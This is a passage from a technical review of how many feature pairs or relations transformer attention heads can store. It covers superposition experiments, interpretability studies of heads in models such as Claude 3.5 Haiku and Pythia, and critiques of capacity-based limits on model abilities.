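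The most realistic test used a complete transformer layer with a very small MLP. The items were 6,144 common tokens, represented by their fixed vectors from GPT-2 small. The model had to learn a permutation that assigned each token a successor. Each context had 16 slots, and the vector in each slot was the sum of two tokens' vectors. Given a query token, the model had to find the slot that contained its successor and name the other token there. For example, if the successor of "red" is "lamp" and one slot contains "lamp" and "river", the correct answer for "red" is "river".

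Adler compared 1, 2, 4 and 8 heads at total key dimensions from 64 to 512, with seven seeds each. Layers with several heads improved steadily as the dimension grew, and the best, with four or eight heads, came close to perfect accuracy at 512. Single heads improved between 64 and 128 dimensions, but from 256 on, many single-head runs collapsed to near-zero accuracy and the rest stalled near 81%.

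### Relations per key dimension

Dividing the number of relations by D_K allows comparison with the naive count of one relation per key dimension. The first three rows below use Adler's fitted formulas. The first two show ranges covering natural and base-2 logarithms because Adler does not state the base for that fit.

| Layer | Relations | D_K | Relations per key dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 items, model width 16 | 512 | 240–340 | 1.5–2.2 |
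| 512 items, model width 64 | 512 | 59–86 | 6.0–8.6 |
| 128 items with 16 targets each, model width 32 | 2,048 | 206 | 9.9 |
| GPT-2 vectors, several heads, nearly perfect | 6,144 | 512 | 12 |
| GPT-2 vectors, one head, 81% correct | about 5,000 | 256 | 19 |

All of these layers exceed the naive count, including the single heads that stalled. The figure of 81% of relations learned in the last row is a rough conversion, since a correct answer only requires the right slot to outscore 15 others. Although the single head has the higher figure, layers with several heads answered more questions correctly at the same total key dimension of 256.

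The figures rise with model width because each key dimension adds 2 · d_model weights. The permutation layers at the threshold stored about a third to a half of a bit per query or key weight, and the layers with 16 targets per item stored about 0.6 bits. These values are slightly too high, because an F1 score of 0.99 allows some errors. Gradient descent therefore came within a factor of about two or three of the counting bound for one-bit weights.

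The layers with GPT-2 vectors were much further from the bound. Storing a permutation of 6,144 items takes about 68,000 bits, which is 9% of what these layers' 786,432 query and key weights could hold at one bit each.

### Whether a single head must pay the penalty

The calculation for one head applies only to heads that recover the items and then assign signatures to them, so, as Adler notes, it is not a lower bound on all single-head designs. In the random-projection construction of Vaintrob and colleagues, leakage occurs only in the keys, so a single head needs a width of order (m/d_model) · log m, the same as the total width of Adler's many heads.

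The table compares the designs for 6,144 items in a model of width 768. Each design has a total key dimension of 512. The errors are fractions of the correct score. The last column assumes random item vectors, normally distributed errors and a threshold of half the correct score.

| Design | Heads | Typical error in one head's score | Wrong pairs accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 1 of width 512 | 0.41 | 110 |
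| Signatures | 8 of width 64 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 7 |
| Random projection | 1 of width 512 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

With signatures, eight heads are much better than one. But a single head with a random projection makes far fewer mistakes than the eight signature heads. Splitting the projected head into eight would not reduce its main source of error, because each part would have an eighth of the relations but also an eighth of the width. The penalty that grows with m/d_model therefore comes from Adler's template and does not apply to single heads in general.

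### Possible causes of the measured gap

The trained single heads still did worse, although nothing forced them to use signatures. Adler's experiments do not separate the possible causes. The analysis below is based on the published results, and its conclusions are less certain than the measurements.

In the small models, the main cause is probably rank saturation. A head's QK matrix is d_model × d_model, so making a head wider than the model adds nothing. A layer with many heads can exceed this limit because each head has its own matrix. For 512 items in a model of width 16, the fitted D_K is at least 240, or 15 times the width at which a single head stops improving.

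The exact limit for linear memories gives an estimate of what a single head can do, since a QK matrix must likewise give the right item the highest score. Setting d_model² equal to 2m ln(m) allows about 36 items at width 16, 109 at width 32 and 350 at width 64. This agrees with the results:

| Model width | Items | Estimated limit for one head | Result for one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 36 | failed |
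| 32 | 64 | 109 | competitive |
| 32 | 256 | 109 | failed |
| 64 | 512 | 350 | failed |

The estimate is rough because the formula is exact only for large models and allows no errors. It probably understates the limit at these small widths.

Even below saturation, a wide head has more redundant weights than several narrow ones with the same total key dimension, because the redundancy from changes of basis grows with the square of the head dimension. In a model of width 768 with a total key dimension of 512, one head has 524,288 free parameters and eight heads have 753,664. That is 44% more, but the advantage does not keep growing with the number of items.

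Neither effect explains why single heads stalled on GPT-2 vectors. For random vectors, the limit for linear memories would allow about 8,700 relations at rank 64 and 28,700 at full rank, and the task has only 6,144. GPT-2's token vectors are not random, and overlaps between them may lower these limits. Adler's formula for softmax does not clearly predict a gap for a task of this size either. With m/d_model = 8 and ln(m) = 8.7, the predicted saving is a factor of about 0.9 times an unknown constant.

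Training difficulties are a more likely cause. Runs that differed only in their random seed either collapsed or reached 81%, and making the head wider did not improve the better runs.

The task may also favour several heads for a reason unrelated to interference. Adler designed it so that the model never has to attend to more than one slot. But a slot's vector is a plain sum that doesn't mark "lamp" as the successor and "river" as the answer. To rule out "lamp", the layer must use the identity of "red" a second time. The MLP is far too small to store all 6,144 successors, but the layer could also attend to "red" and write a vector that makes "lamp" less likely.

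Several heads can divide these two jobs, whereas a single head must split its attention and use one OV matrix for both. A model that found the right slot but could not tell the slot's two tokens apart would be correct about half the time, so the runs with 81% accuracy had partly solved this problem.

### More heads can make patterns easier to learn

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence that the number of heads affects training. In one task, a small transformer reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. The model has to learn which three bits to attend to for each output.

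The loss stayed flat for long periods, then fell suddenly each time the model learned the pattern for another output bit. When the researchers added the correct pattern to the attention scores by hand, the model learned the task almost at once, so the main obstacle was finding the pattern, not representing it. Adding heads made learning more efficient, while widening them beyond a minimum width helped less and less. Each head starts from different random weights, so a layer with more heads may have more chances to find a useful pattern.

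A layer may also need more heads to learn a task than to perform it. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that removing several heads from trained transformers often caused no statistically significant loss in performance, and that some layers worked with only one head. Adler takes such results as a sign that the layers had more capacity than they needed.

### Combining several heads exactly into one

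Several heads have one advantage that does not depend on interference or training. Each head has its own softmax, so they can make separate choices at the same time. In *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked how many keys a single head would need to reproduce the summed output of several heads exactly.

Their example has d heads with two keys each. The keys are the numbers 0 and 1, and so are the values. Head j receives its own number qⱼ as a query and returns

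σ(qⱼ) = e^(qⱼ) / (1 + e^(qⱼ))

This is close to 0 for a very negative query and close to 1 for a very positive one, so each head acts as a soft yes-or-no test. The layer adds up the results.

To obtain the same sum from one softmax, one can multiply the denominators. For two heads,

(1 + e^(q₁))(1 + e^(q₂)) = 1 + e^(q₁) + e^(q₂) + e^(q₁ + q₂)

The right-hand side is the denominator of a single head with four keys, one for each combination of choices. The keys' values are 0, 1, 1 and 2. With d heads there are 2^d combinations, so 12 heads with 24 keys in total become one head with 4,096 keys.

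Usami and colleagues prove that no other choice of keys and values needs fewer. Their proof increases the length of a query while keeping its direction fixed:

1. In almost every direction, one key eventually receives nearly all the attention. The output of the single head approaches the value of that key.
2. The correct sum approaches the number of positive coordinates in the query, since each positive coordinate contributes 1 and each negative one contributes 0.
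3. The directions in which a given key wins form a convex region. If this region contained directions in which some coordinate has different signs, it would also contain two almost identical directions whose correct outputs differ by 1. The key has only one value, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

Each of the 2^d sign patterns therefore needs its own key. The same proof covers approximate copies if the error stays below some fixed number smaller than ½ for all queries.

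Using a few heads instead of one greatly reduces the number of keys needed. To make 12 such choices exactly, H heads need at least H · 2^(12/H) keys in total, which is 4,096 for one head, 128 for two and 24 for six.

An approximate copy may not need the extra keys when the queries are short. If the layer averages 16 choices and the query has a length of at most 1, a constant output of ½ is always within about 0.062 of the right answer. An exact copy would still need 65,536 keys.

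Tests on heads from a GPT-2 model gave mixed results. Usami and colleagues compressed the keys and values of a 16-token prefix, either for two separate heads or for one fused head with the same amount of memory. The fused head had a lower average relative error with about 4 kilobytes (0.45 versus 0.49), but the separate heads had a lower error with about 8 kilobytes (0.34 versus 0.53).

These results concern the number of keys in a context, whereas Adler counts relations stored in the weights. They also involve several choices at once, while each item in Adler's permutation tasks has only one target. They therefore give a different reason for having several heads, rather than supporting the explanation based on interference. This reason applies even if a single head could store every relation without error.

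### Fewer, wider heads in language models

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, found, however, that language models of a given size work better with fewer, wider heads on tasks that involve finding information in long texts. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the layers that attend to the whole text, they varied the head dimension but kept the total width of the queries fixed, so wider heads meant fewer heads.

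| Head dimension | Heads, 0.6B model | Score | Heads, 3B model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 31 | 32 | 36 |
| 256 | 8 | 35 | 16 | 37 |
| 512 | 4 | 41 | 8 | 51 |

The scores, out of 100, are averages over 13 tasks and text lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. The evidence is limited because each 3B score comes from a single run, and the smaller models' scores varied by about 4 to 8 points between runs. Head dimension had little effect on pretraining loss or on tasks with short texts.

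The query and key dimensions mattered more than the value dimension. Among 0.6B models with eight heads, one with wide queries and keys but narrow values scored 38, while one with the widths reversed scored 31.

These results are consistent with Adler's theory, which also requires wider heads in longer contexts. In the construction with signatures, a head needs about 330 dimensions to guarantee the correct token 90% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, and about 860 among 262,144. A language model also has many layers, so the number of relations one layer can encode may not limit retrieval.

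Sharper attention does not fully explain the advantage of wide heads. After training on long texts, heads of dimension 256 and 512 concentrated their attention to a similar degree, but the models with 512 scored higher. Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-text training for the 0.6B models with all the query, key, value and output weights frozen. Scores rose by 0, 4 and 7 points for head dimensions of 128, 256 and 512. Updating the attention weights too added only about two points in each case, so most of the benefit of wide heads at this stage came from changes in other parts of the model, such as the embeddings and MLPs.

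## What the heads of trained language models are found to do

Adler chose the relations for each trained layer in advance and could then check how many the layer had learned. No such list exists for heads in language models, and writing one would be an enormous task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 10 million features, which allows 100 trillion feature pairs for each head. The features in many of these pairs never occur together in real text, so a high score for such a pair wouldn't show that the head uses it. Studies of heads in language models have therefore described behaviours or measured dimensions, and none appears to have counted the pairs that a head tests.

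### One head with three behaviours

The HeadVis tool shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and which features raise a given score. One head that Luger and colleagues examined, in an early layer, helps the model track the width of a line. On ordinary text, it also does two other things, both of which depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

| Behaviour | Example | Attends from | Attends to |
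|---|---|---|---|
| Line width | two line breaks | the later line break | the earlier one |
| Years | 1776, split into "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| Split words | "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" | "interpret" |

To check whether these behaviours also differ inside the head, the researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Most of the examples the researchers browsed fitted one of these behaviours.

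Three behaviours are few compared with a head dimension of 64 or 128, but one behaviour can involve many feature pairs. The head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986, a total of 987 token pairs. All of them share the key token "1", so a single head dimension could be enough, as it could for any list of pairs with one feature in common. With split words, both tokens in the pair vary. The head might store a long list of arbitrary pairs recording which word pieces belong together, or it might follow a simple rule, such as attending from any piece that continues a word to the piece before it. The study does not establish which.

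Luger and colleagues found the cutoff at 1986 only when they tried one year after another in the same prompt. It had not been visible in the attention patterns or the features. A description based on a few examples can therefore suggest that a head covers more pairs than it does.

Researchers call a head with several unrelated behaviours polysemantic. Luger and colleagues point out that such a head does not need superposition, because it can write the results of different behaviours in different directions, and later layers can distinguish them using only this head's output. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so other neurons have to indicate which of its meanings applies. The researchers have not determined whether their head shares its three behaviours with other heads. As a more direct test, they suggest replacing the head with three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and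 comparing the combined output with the original.

### Matches that follow a rule

Induction heads in early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly match identical tokens, while those in the middle layers also match related tokens. When a line of a poem ends in "gleam", one head attends to the line break after an earlier line that ended in "dream". The largest contribution to the attention score comes from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV part copies the attended token, as in any induction head, which makes the model more likely to predict another line break.

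Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match words across languages, match opposites, match "aunt" with "uncle", and match the first item of one list with the first item of another. A head that matches rhyming words, for example, would need a very long list if it had a separate entry for every pair. If earlier layers have already computed a feature for each sound, the head needs only one entry per sound. The large number of word pairs it matches is therefore the result of computation in several layers.

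Another head in a middle layer attends from a token to items that do not belong with it. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi, who did not play for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that name five cities and then state that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Random choice would give 20%.

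The head's queries and keys explain this preference. After subtracting the average query and the average key, Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with the keys of various cities:

| Comparison | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

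The head's weights thus turn the weak similarity between a country and its own cities into a strongly negative score, so cities elsewhere score higher even though their scores are near zero. One linear map with this effect could cover many countries and cities, like the identity in a copy-checking head but with the opposite sign. The result is good evidence for such a map, at least for places, but a head with this map doesn't have to store each country's cities separately.

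The behaviour is less consistent in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median attention for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit the rule, and some had nothing to do with places. The researchers think they have found only part of what the head does.

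Kamath and colleagues found a similar use of match and mismatch when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, while discordance heads do so when they don't. The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so their behaviour is not limited to colours.

The eigenvalues of the QK matrices tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. A matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to give high scores to tokens with similar features, and one with mostly negative eigenvalues does the reverse. This again suggests a broad rule for comparing tokens, but Kamath and colleagues write that they still need to determine how many kinds of property these heads can check.

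### Different features in nearly the same direction

A head can use fewer dimensions by mapping features that should have the same effect to nearly the same direction. Luger and colleagues found signs of this in a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions.

In a multiple-choice question, the head matches a query feature for "about to give an answer" with a key feature for "correct answer". But such questions are rare in ordinary text, and none of the examples that activated the head most strongly contained one. The head was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue between two speakers. Each case involved different features, but the OV part always copied content from the attended token.

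Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature and other features through the head's key weights and compared the results. The features closest to "correct answer" also marked relevant content, but in wider contexts than multiple-choice questions. These features were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head mapped them close together. The same pattern appeared on the query side.

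This resembles the construction that tests groups of features with a single term. Such a term also accepts unwanted combinations, but these may do little harm here because some of them never occur. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. A head can then use one direction for several tasks without interference between them.

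PCA did not separate this head's activity into clusters. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general behaviour, finding the content the model is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. Whether the head performs one behaviour or dozens depends partly on how broadly one defines a behaviour.

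### Toy models of attention superposition

Each of these studies looks at one head at a time. If a layer spreads a behaviour over several heads, the heads may not make sense individually. Researchers first explored this possibility in small models, where they could choose the behaviours.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes a toy task built from skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". All the patterns began with the same token, but the correct prediction depended on the latest token. As in the earlier "keep" example, a single head can't handle several such patterns without errors. When there were more patterns than heads, the trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads, which the researchers interpreted as attention superposition.

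Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) described a simpler explanation. Two heads can handle a large number of these patterns without any error. Suppose 4 should follow "0 … 1", and 5 should follow "0 … 2":

| Text | Copying head | Negative-copying head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | attends to 1, raises 4 | attends to 0, writes nothing | 4 |
| 0 … 2 | attends to 2, raises 5 | attends to 0, writes nothing | 5 |
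| 3 … 1 | attends to 1, raises 4 | attends to 1, lowers 4 | no preference |

The copying head always predicts as if the shared token were present, and the negative-copying head cancels this prediction when the token is absent. Two heads arranged this way could complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without mixing them up.

Trained models did not separate the two roles this cleanly, and each head took on a share of the patterns. Even so, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name. The original argument was based on comparing the number of patterns with the number of heads, but the task has only one condition to check, whether the shared token is present. Two heads are enough to check it, however many patterns there are.

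Other researchers then designed a task they called OV-coherent, in which the latest token is always the same. Each text contains two signals among irrelevant tokens, and each signal can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The model has to identify the pair regardless of order, so there are ten possible answers. A one-layer model with two heads learned to do this perfectly.

Its heads ranked the signals in opposite orders. Head A attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head B preferred 1, then 4, then 3, then 2. If the text contains 3 and 4, head A attends to 3. Since it would have attended to a 2 if there were one, its output can rule out every pair that contains a 2, and it raises only 1–3, 3–3 and 3–4. Head B attends to 4, so its output can rule out every pair that contains a 1, and it raises only 2–4, 3–4 and 4–4. The only pair that both heads raise is 3–4.

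One head is also enough for this task if it has at least four dimensions. It can attend to both signals equally, and each signal raises the scores of all the pairs that contain it, so the pair that matches both scores highest. But the trained models also succeeded with two heads of dimension 1, which is too narrow for that method. In that case, the order in which a head prefers tokens supplies information that the copied vector can't hold, because attending to one token implies that the text contains none of the tokens ranked above it.

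A third design, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), came closer to superposition in the usual sense. The researchers generated five artificial heads whose OV weights and attention patterns were random and mostly zeros, then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined effect. The model arranged the five behaviours in the space of its two heads much as features are arranged in "Toy Models of Superposition". When the OV weights were not mostly zeros, superposition largely disappeared.

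This model received the five attention patterns as input and learned only how to mix them. The attention weights in a mixed pattern did not have to be positive or add up to one, whereas softmax guarantees both in a real head. The result therefore shows that two heads can share five behaviours if the right mixtures of patterns are available, but not that trained query and key weights can produce those mixtures.

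### Behaviours spread over heads in language models

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested the idea on an 18-layer language model in 2025. They trained multi-token transcoders, which imitate one layer with a large set of features, in this case 100,000, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature has three parts:

1. An encoder detects the feature at the token that supplies the information.
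2. A fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns carries the feature to other tokens.
3. A decoder writes the result there.

For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also made less sense on inspection, and more of them connected seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers said this moderately increased their confidence in attention superposition.

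Heads that duplicate each other may also account for some of the difference. If two heads carry the same information, the unrestricted transcoder can represent their joint effect with one feature, while the restricted one may need a feature for each head. Consistent with this, the features for induction drew mainly on heads already known to perform induction. The comparison can't separate this duplication from superposition, which would mean that the layer has more behaviours than heads.

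Jermyn and colleagues also used the transcoders to study how many dimensions an attention behaviour moves. They grouped features that used nearly the same mixture of heads and therefore had nearly the same attention pattern. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, so there was no typical number of dimensions. They had expected many small groups, for patterns like "keep … in mind", and a few large ones, for copying.

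In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for behaviours spread over layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the values of the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. Joint training would also halve the number if both layers carried exactly the same features, because the separate autoencoders would count each feature twice. The result is therefore strong evidence that the layers share information, but weaker evidence that they jointly carry out single behaviours.

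Jermyn and colleagues became more confident in attention superposition across both heads and layers. A year later, the HeadVis team, which included Jermyn, still suspected that some behaviours are spread over several heads but reported no confirmed example in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to recognise in any one head and becomes clear only when several are examined together.

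*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different trained replacement for attention layers, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Lorsa replaces a few heads with thousands of units that can each write in only one direction. Unlike the transcoders, it learns its own query and key weights.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
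|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

These counts don't measure how many behaviours the original layers have, because He and colleagues chose the number of units, and most of them were inactive after training. Each replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original but doesn't fully reproduce its output, leaving about 11% of the variance unexplained in one test on Pythia-160M.

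The researchers then traced each unit in the Pythia replacement back to the original heads and counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of the unit's output. One head was enough for about half of the units. About a quarter needed two heads, an eighth needed three, and another eighth needed more. The paper's main text gives a lower share of units spread over several heads, about 25% instead of half.

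A unit that helps to predict a repeated "you" draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer, both of which perform induction. As with the transcoders, the two heads may just be doing the same work.

One comparison suggests that the original attention patterns work well for most of the units. When He and colleagues fixed the replacement's query and key weights to those of the original heads, the unexplained variance rose only from 11.2% to 12.4%. By this measure, the learned patterns capture only a little that the originals miss.

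In Llama-3.1-8B, some of the units handle arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last token:

- One responds to numbers from 27 to 43.
- Another responds to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6.
- The third responds to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 passes all three tests. Three more units identify 62 by testing whether a number ends in 2, lies between 55 and 99, and lies between 38 and 63. The layer can therefore transmit many different numbers by combining a few overlapping tests, without a separate unit for each number.

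The units can respond to operations other than addition. The one that detects a final 2 in the second number of a sum, for example, also responds to multiplication by 2 or 12 and to division by 2. This makes it harder to say how many behaviours a unit represents, even though each unit writes in a single direction.

### Splitting scores into single feature pairs

The most direct way to find out what a head tests would be to rewrite its scores as a list of feature pairs. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a method they call QK diagonalization. It learns numbered query features and key features, and each query feature can interact only with the key feature of the same number. The method adds up the pairs' scores, applies softmax and compares the result with the head's real attention pattern.

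In almost every version of the method, on the order of a thousand features accounted for nearly all the induction. Some matched surnames, others syllables that start with C or K, and others words for directions. A thousand is far more than the dimension of a typical head, but it isn't a count of the pairs that one head tests, because some versions covered all the heads in a layer. It was also hard to reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features, and adding more features did not help.

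Lorsa has a similar limit. Each of its units writes in one direction, and He and colleagues would have preferred query and key weights of dimension 1 as well. But performance fell sharply when they reduced the query and key dimension below 64, the head dimension of Pythia-160M, even when they kept the total number of parameters the same.

Both results could come from training difficulties, but they would also be expected if heads rely on broad linear maps, which compare many directions at once and are poorly described by a short list of feature pairs. Luger and colleagues likewise suspect that no sum of heads of dimension 1 can approximate every real head well. They leave open whether most attention behaviours need two to six dimensions or nearly as many as the head has.

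Franco and colleagues returned to their toy model to test what happens when a head has to test more separate feature pairs than it has dimensions. They trained heads of dimension 5 on 5 to 10 feature pairs of decreasing importance. The most important feature pairs still had one singular-vector pair each, while the least important ones shared the singular-vector pair with the smallest σ. Heads of dimension 10 trained on 10 to 20 feature pairs gave the same result.

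With ten pairs and five dimensions, four pairs would each have their own dimension and the other six would share the fifth. The head can't distinguish pairs that share a dimension. If a1 belongs with b1 and a2 with b2, and the two pairs share a dimension, the head will also respond to a1 with b2. By contrast, the random-projection construction spreads small errors evenly over the whole list.

The difference may depend on how often features occur. In this toy model's default setting, each feature appears in about half of the tokens, but superposition works best when features are rare. The features can also move during training, and only one head reads them. Franco and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it does not establish how a head in a language model would handle an overfull list.

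In Pythia-160M, one to four terms usually explain why a head attends to a token. A few large values of σ do not account for this pattern on their own. When the singular vectors were rotated at random and every σ was kept the same, the scores no longer depended on so few terms. The largest contributions also often came from terms with some of the smallest σ values, so a weak direction in a head's weights can matter a great deal for a particular pair of tokens.

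### How many dimensions one property takes up

Lee and colleagues measured the size of individual properties inside a head's query and key space. Their method needs a property chosen in advance, such as "is a fruit", and works in three steps:

1. Multiply each query by the key of a token that has the matching property, which gives a d_head × d_head table of products, and average the tables over many prompts.
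2. Do the same with keys that lack the match but are otherwise as similar as possible.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and count how many singular values it takes to capture 99% of the sum of their squares.

The method recovered the correct number for each hidden code in toy heads with enough dimensions, but not in heads where the codes had to share dimensions. Superposition can therefore make its results misleading.

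The method was applied to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, whose heads have 128 dimensions, and to Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads attend to all the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each took up a single dimension in these heads. Swapping these components between the keys of two tokens moved much more attention from one category to another than swapping five random dimensions did. It did not move all of the attention, so the head must also use information that the method missed.

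In a second task, the model had to say which of nine boxes contained a certain object. A head can find the right box from the object's position in the list or from the object's identity. Position usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Two or three dimensions for nine positions is well below one per position, similar to the keys on a circle, which can far outnumber the dimensions they occupy.

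The number of dimensions did not seem to grow with the number of objects used for the measurement, which suggests a shared code for objects and another for positions, rather than separate storage for each item. Swapping both components moved most of the attention to a different box. Together, the two components take up at most about 13 of the head's 128 dimensions, which leaves most of them available for other properties.

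That figure may be too low. A direction one tenth as strong as the strongest adds at most 1% to the sum of squares, so the 99% cutoff can exclude it. The study also left part of the attention scores unexplained. It shows how much space two properties occupy, but calculating a head's total load would require knowing all the other properties the head uses.

### Unused dimensions and removable heads

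Some measurements suggest that heads do not use all their dimensions. In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran 11 language models on three collections of English text and applied PCA to the keys of every head. In models with a head dimension of 128, about 80 dimensions on average captured 90% of the variation in the keys. The number was similar for all three collections and especially low in the first layers of most models.

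If the keys varied equally in all directions, capturing 90% of their variation would take 116 dimensions, so comparing 80 with 116 gives a fairer measure of the unused space than comparing it with 128. Using only 80 dimensions also increases interference only modestly, since two random directions typically overlap by 0.112 in 80 dimensions and by 0.088 in 128. A head confined to 80 dimensions could still test many more feature pairs than the naive count.

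The models can often find the most relevant tokens with even fewer dimensions. Singhania and colleagues ranked tokens by scores computed from a quarter to half of the dimensions, then computed full scores only for the top 12.5% to 25% of tokens. This made attention up to 45% faster in one model, while accuracy fell by an average of 6.8% across eight models and six benchmarks. OpenAttention's more recent result, described earlier, also supports this.

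But PCA of the keys ignores the queries, so it measures how much the keys vary along a direction, not how much that direction matters for attention. A direction in which keys rarely differ may still determine where the head attends when a rare feature appears. The large contributions from small singular values in Pythia-160M are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Singhania and colleagues also compute the final scores with all the dimensions, so their method doesn't show that a model could do without the low-variance ones.

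*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* reported that whole heads can easily be removed from trained models, but this result is similarly ambiguous. If removing a head lowers a benchmark score only slightly, the head may do little, its behaviours may be rare in the test, or other heads may be able to take over. Kamath and colleagues found signs that other heads take over in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", they altered the scores in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they prevented the remaining heads from changing their attention in response, fewer than half as many alterations were enough. A head can therefore carry out a behaviour that the model would still perform without it.

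## What head capacity can and cannot say about a model's abilities

When one head fails, other heads can often compensate, so a limit on a head is not automatically a limit on the model. A capacity argument gives a valid upper bound on a model only if it covers every route by which the model could do the task, including the MLPs, the embeddings and any text that the model writes and then reads back. The argument must also either hold for every setting of the weights or be based on the actual weights of one trained model. Most arguments that start from the head dimension do neither.

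### Adding up heads

The simplest estimate for a whole model multiplies the naive count per head by the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads of dimension 64, which gives 9,216 feature pairs or stored items. The actual number could be higher, because a single head can test seven times its naive count of arbitrary pairs and many more pairs that share structure. The estimate also ignores the MLPs and embeddings, which hold more than three quarters of the model's weights. The actual number could also be lower, since several heads may do the same work.

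An experiment by Basareh and colleagues shows how far off such an estimate can be. They trained one-layer models with a single head, whose dimension equalled the model width, and looked for the smallest width that could memorise a set of random facts without errors. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts, although the naive count for this model is 19. The embedding table held 99% of the parameters, so the model could memorise the facts without storing them in the head.

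### A published limit on state tracking

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use a more elaborate estimate of head capacity to explain why language models fail at long chains of exact steps. In their main task, a model must turn one ordering of up to 16 elements into another by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the fewest swaps that can solve it. The "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%. It was between 19 and 31 for the twelve models they tested.

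Their capacity formula allows one attention layer to pass on about

H · log₂(L) · √d_head bits

where H is the number of heads and L is the context length. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which position a head reads. The square root is an "effective rank", the number of directions in the values that a head can reliably distinguish. Guo and colleagues state that this square root is a modelling assumption and does not follow from their other premises.

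This formula gives a head of dimension 128 an effective rank of about 11, but the head's output still contains 128 numbers, and nothing in the architecture prevents a trained head from using all of them. Replacing 11 with 128 would make the estimate eleven times higher. The formula also covers only one layer and leaves out the MLPs and the residual stream, which can carry information forward without another attention step.

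Even with the assumption, the limit is too high to explain the failures. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose dimensions are not public, the researchers assumed 96 heads of dimension 128 and a context of 128,000 tokens. The formula then gives a limit of 18,425 bits, while recording the order of 16 elements takes only 44.3 bits. They conclude that total capacity does not limit the models.

The horizon comes from a separate model of errors. It assumes that the chance of a mistake at each step, given that all earlier steps were correct, grows in a straight line with the number of steps. For GPT-4o, the fitted chance at step d is 0.02 + 0.001d. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right gives

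P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m²), approximately

which falls to one half at about 22 steps. The multiplication is a valid proof, but its result depends entirely on the assumed error rates. Those rates come from the same accuracy measurements that the formula is meant to explain, so its agreement with GPT-4o's measured horizon of 22 is not an independent prediction. Guo and colleagues describe a rigorous link between the capacity formula and the error model as an open problem.

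| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A head passes on about √d_head · log₂(L) bits | Assumption about effective rank |
| The bits of different heads add up | Assumption that heads are nearly independent |
| Errors become more likely with each step | Fit to accuracy measurements |
| Long chains without errors are unlikely | Proof, given the error rates |
| Accuracy reaches 50% at a depth of 19 to 31 | Measurement |
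| The horizon grows with the square root of model width | Fit to four models |

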